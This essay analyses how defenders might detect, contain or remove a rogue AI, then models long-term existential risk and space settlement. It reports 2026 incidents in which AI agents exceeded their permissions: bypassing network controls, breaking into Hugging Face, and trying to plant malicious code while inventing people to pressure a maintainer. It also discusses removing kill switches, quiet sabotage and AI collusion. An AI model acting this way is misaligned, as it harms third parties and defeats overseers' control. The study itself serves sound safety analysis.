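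If a rogue AI began with 1,000 chips and doubled that number every month, it would have two million after about 11 months. Defenders would face 8,000 chips if they noticed it after three months, and 64,000 after six. If the model were efficient enough to run on ordinary computers, it would have far more places to hide.

### Noticing and locating it

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long defenders can take to notice an AI that is acting without permission. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise with internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project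 and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert. But the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time. When AISI published its report, it still couldn't tell to what extent the agent had believed its targets were fictional.

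OpenAI took longer to notice its own incident. Its agents began bypassing controls on internet access on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were trying to solve a test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face might have had the answers. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and admitted that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. If the model had been copying itself and the number of copies had doubled every day, one copy would have become about 2,000 in the 11 days from 8 to 19 July.

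Hugging Face detected and stopped an attack by an AI model, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it still didn't know which model was responsible. Such uncertainty could be dangerous if the victim were a government. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior American security officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that identifying the attacker was essential to the international response. A president who mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese operation could start a war and still not stop the AI.

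AI also helped Hugging Face to investigate. Its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. This shows that downloadable weights can help defenders, who might otherwise be locked out of the tools they need during an attack, though Hugging Face does not regard it as an argument against safety filters. Developers could solve much of this problem by approving defenders for less restricted access in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident.

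Developers may need to search old records as well as watch for new attacks. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it. Anthropic then scanned its records for other cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. Anthropic found nothing similar or worse. Developers can search only the activity they were able to record, so they would miss what a stolen copy was doing.

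### Removing every copy

Hugging Face removed its intruder by repairing the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. A rogue AI that could copy itself would be harder to remove. If it were running on 10,000 machines and defenders had a 99.9% chance of cleaning each one, ten copies would survive on average. To have a 99% chance of removing every copy, defenders would need to miss no more than about one machine in a million, assuming their mistakes were independent.

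Defenders don't always need to delete every copy of a rogue model. If they removed nearly all the copies, fixed the flaws that had let the model spread and kept the remaining copies from getting more computers, they could reduce it to a manageable nuisance. But one remaining copy could be enough to design a pathogen, and a copy on an unplugged disk could stay hidden for decades until someone ran it.

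According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are building emergency shutdown systems, but researchers don't know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade shutdown. A shutdown system might work very well on the company's own computers, but a thief could leave it out of a stolen copy, and an escaped model might remove it.

### Can good AIs contain a bad one?

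Defenders would have their own AI systems, and in most hopeful depictions they have far more of them than the rogue AI has. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered how much this would help in a world where people control 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If people split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep about 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

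This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. For example, if the AI made money by running factories, people could have their own AIs run factories too. The influence they gained would need to be flexible, so that they could decide later how to use it.

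The table compares two cases in which a rogue starts with 1% of the world's computing power. In the first, everyone's computing power doubles each year. In the second, the rogue's doubles every six months.

| Years | Rogue's share if it grows as fast as everyone else | Rogue's share if it grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% |
| 7 | 1% | 56% |
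| 10 | 1% | 91% |

A rogue AI's resources might grow faster than people's because it would reinvest everything, while people would also spend money on housing, holidays and health care. In Christiano's example, an AI devotes all its resources to the future while people devote only a tenth of theirs, and the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. A majority could reduce this advantage by taxing savings, but it would be hard to tax an AI that nobody could find.

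Having to hide would slow the rogue down, and defenders could also shut down its computers. In the faster-growth case, shutting down about 6% of them each month would keep the rogue's share at 1%, and shutting down more than 11% would reduce the number it has. So defenders would not need to find every copy immediately, as long as they kept finding copies faster than the rogue could replace them.

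Christiano lists 11 ways the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be that people might not know how to build a capable, aligned AI, so they could not copy a strategy that required one. Several others matter even if people have such an AI. People need food and healthy ecosystems, so an AI that needs neither could threaten them with a plague. An AI that cared only about a simple goal could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and people who wanted the world to survive could not copy that threat. People might also be easier to persuade of simple ideologies than of their own complicated values, and slower to cooperate than AIs with easily stated goals.

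Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He points out that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful, as well as copy its strategy. This is probably the best reason for optimism about a rogue AI with 1% of the world's computers, though the majority would still have to find it and agree on what to do about it.

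In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety, raised a different problem. An AI that respects its users' wishes may have to respect their mistakes too, such as rejecting a complicated plan because they don't understand it. A rogue AI can carry out an equally complicated plan without asking anyone. Christiano replied that people could give their AI a broad instruction, such as gaining resources and keeping them under human control, and leave the details to it. That would reduce the delay, but people would have to trust the AI with more decisions.

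In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic about relying on good AIs. He argues that attackers may need only one way to cause a catastrophe, whereas defenders have to protect many things. Good AIs would also have to obey the law and stay within the limits set by their users. A rogue AI could break into thousands of computers to get more computing power, but a law-abiding AI would need the owners' permission even to search those computers for the rogue.

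Governments could reduce this disadvantage by passing emergency laws before a crisis. Good AIs would also have some advantages, since they could use data centres openly, work with the police and ask the public for help. But emergency laws that let defensive AIs enter any computer would come close to creating a guardian, and governments would need to prevent it from abusing that power.

Christiano's argument is also about who controls the distant future rather than who survives the next decade. A rogue AI that never held more than 1% of the world's computing power could still use it to design a virus that killed a billion people. In that case, holding the other 99% would not protect people unless they also had good filters, vaccines or other defences.

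### A six-month lead, quiet sabotage and collusion

Stopping a rogue AI looks harder if it is also the leading AI, as in *AI 2027*. In the online discussion of Buterin's response to that scenario, Kokotajlo argued that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or undermine their defences. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expected the extra work of making an AI safe to set a company back by more than that, so the most careful companies might be too far behind to help.

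Tom Davidson thought that defenders six months behind could still cope. He thought it would be valuable even if only one company solved alignment, and saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project. Kokotajlo replied to Buterin that secure computers would not be enough to win a war, because even if France's power grid resisted every cyberattack, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's largest economies.

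A misaligned AI might also weaken people's defences before any fighting began. Kokotajlo imagined a company that relied on such an AI to develop defensive technology. The AI could put a lot of effort into impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Employees might be disappointed by its priorities without agreeing that they proved bad intentions. He compared this with the public's view of OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list reforms that would limit OpenAI's power, and it would not have adopted most of them, but few people would treat that as proof of a plot.

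Davidson proposed a test in which the company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop holding back. He doubted that a company in a race would go to so much trouble. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought pressure on the AI could work if the whole company took the danger seriously, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from a situation in which only a few junior employees were suspicious.

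The test is worth doing because it takes little work compared with building the defences. But it can reveal only omissions that human experts would notice. An AI could include every good idea on its list and then design an air filter that failed against one particular virus. To catch that flaw, people would have to test the finished filters without relying on the same AI.

Several misaligned AIs might also work together. Finnveden expected that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would have the motive and the ability to overthrow people and divide the world among themselves. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead. One AI could report the others in return for a reward, and people could use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. But AIs planning a coup would have to trust partners who were already breaking the law and lying.

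Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people could not verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which could betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden supported offering deals, but thought people probably would not make a large enough offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. Davidson pointed out that an AI with modest wants might accept much less. But an individual who made such an offer could not guarantee that a later government would honour it.

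The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can find ways to cooperate that their developers did not plan, which makes it risky to assume that separate systems will stay separate. OpenAI's agents unexpectedly began communicating with one another through a shared software service. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These agents were all trying to complete similar tasks, so their behaviour does not show that AIs with different goals would conspire against people.

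### Last resorts

If a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened to kill enormous numbers of people, governments might consider measures that would themselves do great damage. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But the strongest effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, so it would take 50 to 100 weapons to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would also protect many of the computers inside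 them. A metal-sided building without windows would reduce the field tenfold.

Such an attack could easily leave people worse off than the AI. They would lose electricity and communications, while the AI might survive in shielded machines or restore itself from backups. The attack would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be workable. If the rogue AI's location were known, cutting the power to a data centre or a region would do much less harm.

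The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to keep the rogue's copies from spreading or working together. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks or the one that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major exchanges and undersea cables. The naming system might be the easiest to shut down, because nine of its 12 main operators are American and the other three are in allied countries. But local copies of its records would keep many services working for about a day, and a rogue could use the numerical addresses directly.

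Directing internet traffic depends on many companies outside American control. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Disconnecting a few large sites might slow the rogue AI, but Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available. Any shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it, organising the work without the internet while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to function.

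The third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the rogue's copies and delete them. Defenders could give a hunter whole data centres, while the rogue might have only scattered machines. But a hunter might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it and face a second rogue. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still highly speculative.

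He suggests that governments might combine the measures, using AI to attack the rogue AI, an internet shutdown to limit its spread, and a pulse only if everything else had failed, though even this might not be enough. He recommends that countries plan together before a crisis so that each could act quickly on its own territory, but he puts most emphasis on preventing one. His study covers only measures with worldwide reach, so it does not show that smaller measures would fail against a rogue AI that defenders caught early.

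*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan written in advance is not enough for the second kind, so Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. Protection against these incidents would therefore depend on the filters, verified software and other defences that writers such as Buterin rely on.

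These defences would protect people whether the AI had escaped, a terrorist had stolen it or its developer had published it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if society could stop a superintelligence from doing harm, even openly released AI would no longer threaten humanity's survival. That would make a world like Altman's, with cheap and widely available superintelligence, much more believable. But the defences would have to be in place before anyone published a model that could overcome the existing ones, because nobody could take the weights back afterwards.

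## Small yearly risks over a very long future

Even if the defences arrived in time, people would have to keep them working for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI or pathogen. A small chance of failure each year adds up to a large one over centuries, so a world that looks safe in any given year can still be almost certain to end in catastrophe.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it stays at *r* a year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance is 95% after five years and 37% after a century. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, people would need to keep the risk to about one in a hundred million a year.

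| Risk each year | Chance of lasting 5 years | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 37% | almost none | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 99% | 37% | almost none |
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

For the first five years, people in all four worlds would probably notice no difference. Even a world with a yearly risk of 10% would have a 59% chance of five years without a catastrophe. The worlds in the 2045 contest needed to have had AGI for only five years, so their peace is very weak evidence that they are stable.

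Even an existential risk of one in a hundred million a year would be too high over a long enough period. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which is the same rate. At that rate, the chance of surviving a billion years would be about 0.0045%.

These figures apply to catastrophes that can happen only once, such as extinction. People could recover from losing 15% of the population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and then suffer the same loss again. At a yearly risk of 1%, they would face a disaster of that size about once a century.

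### When the risk keeps falling

A society can avoid this outcome if its hazard rate falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and shrinks by 5% of its current value each year. The yearly risks never add up to more than 20 percentage points, and the society's chance of surviving forever is about 82%. If the risk shrank by only 1% a year, the chance would be about 37%. In general, the chance is roughly e^(−*h*/*d*), where *h* is the starting rate and *d* is the fraction by which it shrinks each year.

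The yearly risk can also keep falling forever, but too slowly to make long-term survival likely. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. After 900 years the yearly risk is down to about 0.1%, but the chance of having survived that long is only about 10%, and the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero as more years pass.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. *What is existential security* quotes passages from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) that compare the total risk over the whole future to a budget that every generation has to share. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about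 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk started at 1% and people cut it by a tenth each century, they would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

Ord thinks this might not require more effort every century. An institution that investigates new dangers could protect both the generation that founded it and later ones. The number of dangerous technologies to discover may also be limited.

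The yearly risk would not have to keep falling if it were low enough and the future had an end. *What is existential security* gives the example of a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which would add up to about 1% over a trillion years. That would satisfy the idea behind existential security, which depends on the total risk.

### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows the real world's hazard rate, and readers usually know even less about an imagined world's. Suppose a world is equally likely to have no risk or a risk of 1% per century. The average is 0.5%, but treating that as the known risk understates the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe over long periods.

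| Centuries | Chance of survival if the risk is certainly 0.5% | Chance if it is equally likely to be zero or 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 68% |
| 500 | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 50% |

If there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below 50%, however long the future lasts. This makes the long-term outlook much better than the average yearly risk suggests, but it doesn't protect anyone if the world is in fact dangerous.

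The inhabitants could become more confident as time passed without a catastrophe, but only very slowly. After one safe century, the chance that they lived in the version without risk would rise from 50% to 50.3%. After 100 safe centuries, it would be 73%. An author who sets a story soon after AGI therefore has to give readers another reason to think the world is safe, such as a convincing account of what protects it.

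No real society has zero risk. If the safer rate were tiny rather than zero, the chance would stay near 50% for a very long time and then start falling again.

### Is the danger temporary?

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He attributes almost none of this to natural risks, which he puts at one in ten thousand over the next century. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. These estimates are personal judgements. If people faced a one-in-six risk every century, they would have only about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries.

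Anyone who accepts such estimates and still hopes for a long future has to expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have learned how to destroy themselves but have not yet put limits on what they may do. In his account, the civilisations that survive this period become much safer.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this will happen. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

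Suppose every century carries the same risk *r*, and surviving a century is worth *v*. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries, their chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If they survive, they get this century plus the expected future after it, which together are worth *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives a benefit of only *fv*. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is therefore worth a tenth of a century, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. The cut is more likely to save humanity when the risk is higher, but humanity's expected future is then shorter.

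The benefit of reducing risk is much larger if the danger is short-lived. Thorstad calculates that if a 20% risk per century lasted two centuries and then dropped to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries, the same cut would be worth only three. He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to do a great deal to survive if the danger will pass after the weekend, but if it will last all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

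Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a large drop in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity, for example, might lead governments to care about everyone's safety instead of just their own citizens'. But Thorstad argues that for a country with 5% of the world's population, unity would make the problem at most 20 times as important. Even if that cut a risk of 20% per century by a factor of 20, a risk of 1% per century would remain.

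He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under one authority able to manage the risks. Many depictions with AI guardians assume this, so his doubts count more against depictions that rely on human institutions getting better.

Someone who shares most of these doubts could still think there is a 10% chance that the danger will last only two centuries and then drop to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 16 centuries on average, far more than in the simple model. Reducing the risk also matters to people alive now, as Thorstad acknowledges. With a population of eight billion, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

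### Growing rich enough to be safe

Economists have proposed a reason the risk might fall even if people don't become wiser. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they are willing to spend more on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show how this could make risk rise at first and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

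In their main model, *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. People consume a share *x* of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, where α measures how much technology adds to the danger and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces it.

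In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption the same and use the whole gain for safety, *x* halves and so does the hazard rate. People can therefore become both richer and safer by splitting the gain between consumption and safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then model the choices of a planner who cares much more about the present than the distant future. In a simulation that starts in 1949, the planner at first spends nothing on safety. The risk reaches about 0.1% a year today, keeps rising for about another 25 years, and then falls. From today, the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. In the long run, the yearly risk shrinks by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

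In this model, humanity can survive forever only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer. In a borderline case, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls roughly from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101 to 1 in 102 and so on, and catastrophe is still certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a rate that is common in economics and well above the minimum needed, but economists chose such rates to explain saving and spending, not survival over millennia.

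The model also supports speeding up technology in general. If people have to pass through a dangerous stage, they will be safer spending less time in it. In the simulation, a ten-year leap forward today raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping for ever at today's level would make catastrophe certain, because the present risk would never go away.

One reader of *Existential risk and economic growth*, which discusses an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the risk might drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now treat this case separately. They find that when the danger comes from developing new technology, stopping completely is safest, and faster progress could raise or lower the total risk. Neither case settles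 what would happen after AGI, since existing weapons would remain dangerous while AI systems discovered new ones.

Thorstad criticised the earlier version for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when engineered pathogens and rogue AI come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their present model avoids this problem. Thorstad also objected that the model assumes people choose the best policy, and this objection still applies. Every country gains from safety that others pay for, so each has a reason to pay too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

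How much safety people can buy also matters. In a 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grew quickly with the economy and the returns to research diminished rapidly. One participant in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's paper, suspected that the early results depended mainly on safety research reducing risk very fast. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review to which Trammell contributed, concluded that the early paper should not change readers' views much.

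A world made rich by AGI could afford better protection than ours. But in the 2024 model, restraint has to reduce danger more than technology adds to it (the condition β > α). If scientists discovered one of Nielsen's "dominant" recipes for ruin, which no defence could stop, that condition would fail and wealth alone would not save anyone.

### Keeping protection working for millennia

Ord suggests that science might eventually run out of dangerous discoveries. Even then, people would have to live with the ones they had already made. Bostrom calls a world "permanently vulnerable" if no technology can protect people from such a discovery and they never lose the ability to use it. People in that world could never safely stop policing the discovery's use.

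Suppose a system of inspections and defences works perfectly, except that about once every thousand years it breaks down for ten years. A civil war might interrupt the inspections, or a government might decide that they were a waste of money. If the risk of catastrophe during a breakdown is 1% a year, each breakdown has nearly a 10% chance of ending in one. The society would last a little over 10,000 years on average, even though it was safe 99% of the time. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the risk from each breakdown to about one in 100,000.

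A second system that broke down equally often, but independently, would cut the time people spent without protection from 1% to about 0.01%. But a war or an economic collapse could disable both systems together. A long-lasting society would need some protections that kept working while its institutions were in trouble, such as air filters that local people could repair or a stock of vaccines that did not depend on a central computer.

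A permanent guardian would concentrate much of the danger at the beginning. If it had a 20% chance of being a catastrophe itself but otherwise removed every danger, people would have an 80% chance of surviving for ever. With a constant risk of 1% a year, their chance of surviving would fall below 80% after 23 years, so even a reckless bet on a guardian can look attractive over a long future. But the world that reduced the same 1% risk by 5% a year had an 82% chance of surviving for ever without a guardian. The case for a guardian is much weaker if people have some other way to keep the risk falling.

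Natural dangers also matter over such long periods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past natural disasters and the survival of other mammals, that the risk of natural extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. If the risk were that high, humanity would have only a 32% chance of lasting a million years. A very long-lived society might therefore need to protect itself against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Thorstad points out that technology for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth, and that Ord and others consider research on it unwise for that reason.

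### Spreading to other planets

A society on many planets could survive the loss of one. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space, and *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* defends a similar view. In *Security Among The Stars*, Chris claims more modestly that settling space can increase security significantly if people do it well.

Settling several planets is very good protection against dangers that strike planets separately. If two planets each had an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1%. With six planets, the chance of losing all six would be one in a million.

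But Thorstad argues that this does little to reduce the largest risks, because people cause them and could carry them into space. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth, and attackers could take a pathogen to Mars by spacecraft. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they would take many millennia to build. In reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they live in many places. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the risk would become small enough for humanity to survive very far into the future.

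Settlement could even increase the danger. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, considers threats that could destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy. One is a machine that copies itself, travels between stars and attacks every inhabited planet it finds. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If any settlement could start such a catastrophe, each new settlement would add to the risk for all the others.

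In a comment on the post, Ord gave a simple model of the trade-off in which every planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the planets. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the others.

| Planets | Chance per century that all destroy themselves | Chance per century that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
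|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | about 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost none | 63% | 63% |

Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but they show how settlement could reduce risk at first and then increase it. With 100 billion settled star systems, keeping the total risk of a galaxy-wide catastrophe to 1% per century would require each system's risk of starting one to be about one in ten trillion. Ord suggests that most settlements could lack the means to cause such a catastrophe. Their inhabitants might live in low-technology utopias, for example, or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect the outside.

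Stone wants people to delay interstellar travel until they have a system of government that can prevent these catastrophes. This government would have to spread as fast as the settlers, know every way to cause such a disaster, watch for anyone trying and have the power to stop them. Stone compares these requirements to a description of God. Another commenter, Buck, made the simpler proposal of sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. But people would have to trust those monitors on billions of worlds that radio messages might take thousands of years to reach.

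Whether the danger exists depends on physics nobody fully understands. Stone gave a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, but Lukas Finnveden, who also took part in the discussion of *AI 2027*, replied that experts thought it much less likely that technology could trigger it. Finnveden also expected defenders to have the advantage in a war between stars, because an attacker would have to focus a lot of energy on a small, distant target that defenders could keep moving unpredictably. If both points are right, a large civilisation would be much safer than Stone fears. Stone later explained that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

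### The Culture and *Diaspora*

Banks's Culture has lasted about nine thousand years, much longer than the worlds of 2045. At a constant risk of one in 1,000 a year, it would have had only about a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. At one in 10,000 a year, it would have had a 41% chance. A visitor to the Culture could rule out the higher risk but not the lower one, which would still almost certainly destroy it within the next million years. The Culture's survival is weaker evidence for readers than for the visitor, because Banks decided that it would survive.

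The Culture's people live on ships and artificial worlds scattered across the galaxy, so no single attack is likely to destroy the whole civilisation. Its individual members are less well protected. According to an appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Culture won its war with the Idirans, but the war killed more than 850 billion sentient beings.

The Culture's large number of Minds could be a weakness. If there were a million Minds, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of turning against the Culture and destroying it, the total risk would be about 0.1% a year. At that rate, the Culture would be very unlikely to have survived for nine thousand years. For a 99% chance of lasting that long, each Mind's risk would have to be about one in a trillion a year. Banks makes this more believable by having Minds watch and restrain one another, so one that went bad would not necessarily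 destroy everything, though they would also have to avoid going bad together.

Egan's *Diaspora* gives a better account of natural dangers. A burst of radiation from two colliding neutron stars kills nearly everyone on Earth who still has a biological body, while the digital communities survive. One of these communities then sends a thousand copies of itself towards different stars, so that another local disaster could not destroy them all.

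The copies would be much less useful if the aggressor were one of them. In Ord's model, a thousand settlements would have a total risk of about 0.1% per century, and only a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years. Egan's citizens are immortal, so many of them could expect to live until the catastrophe. Yudkowsky's complaint that Egan never explains why they are peaceful is therefore even more serious once they have spread between the stars.
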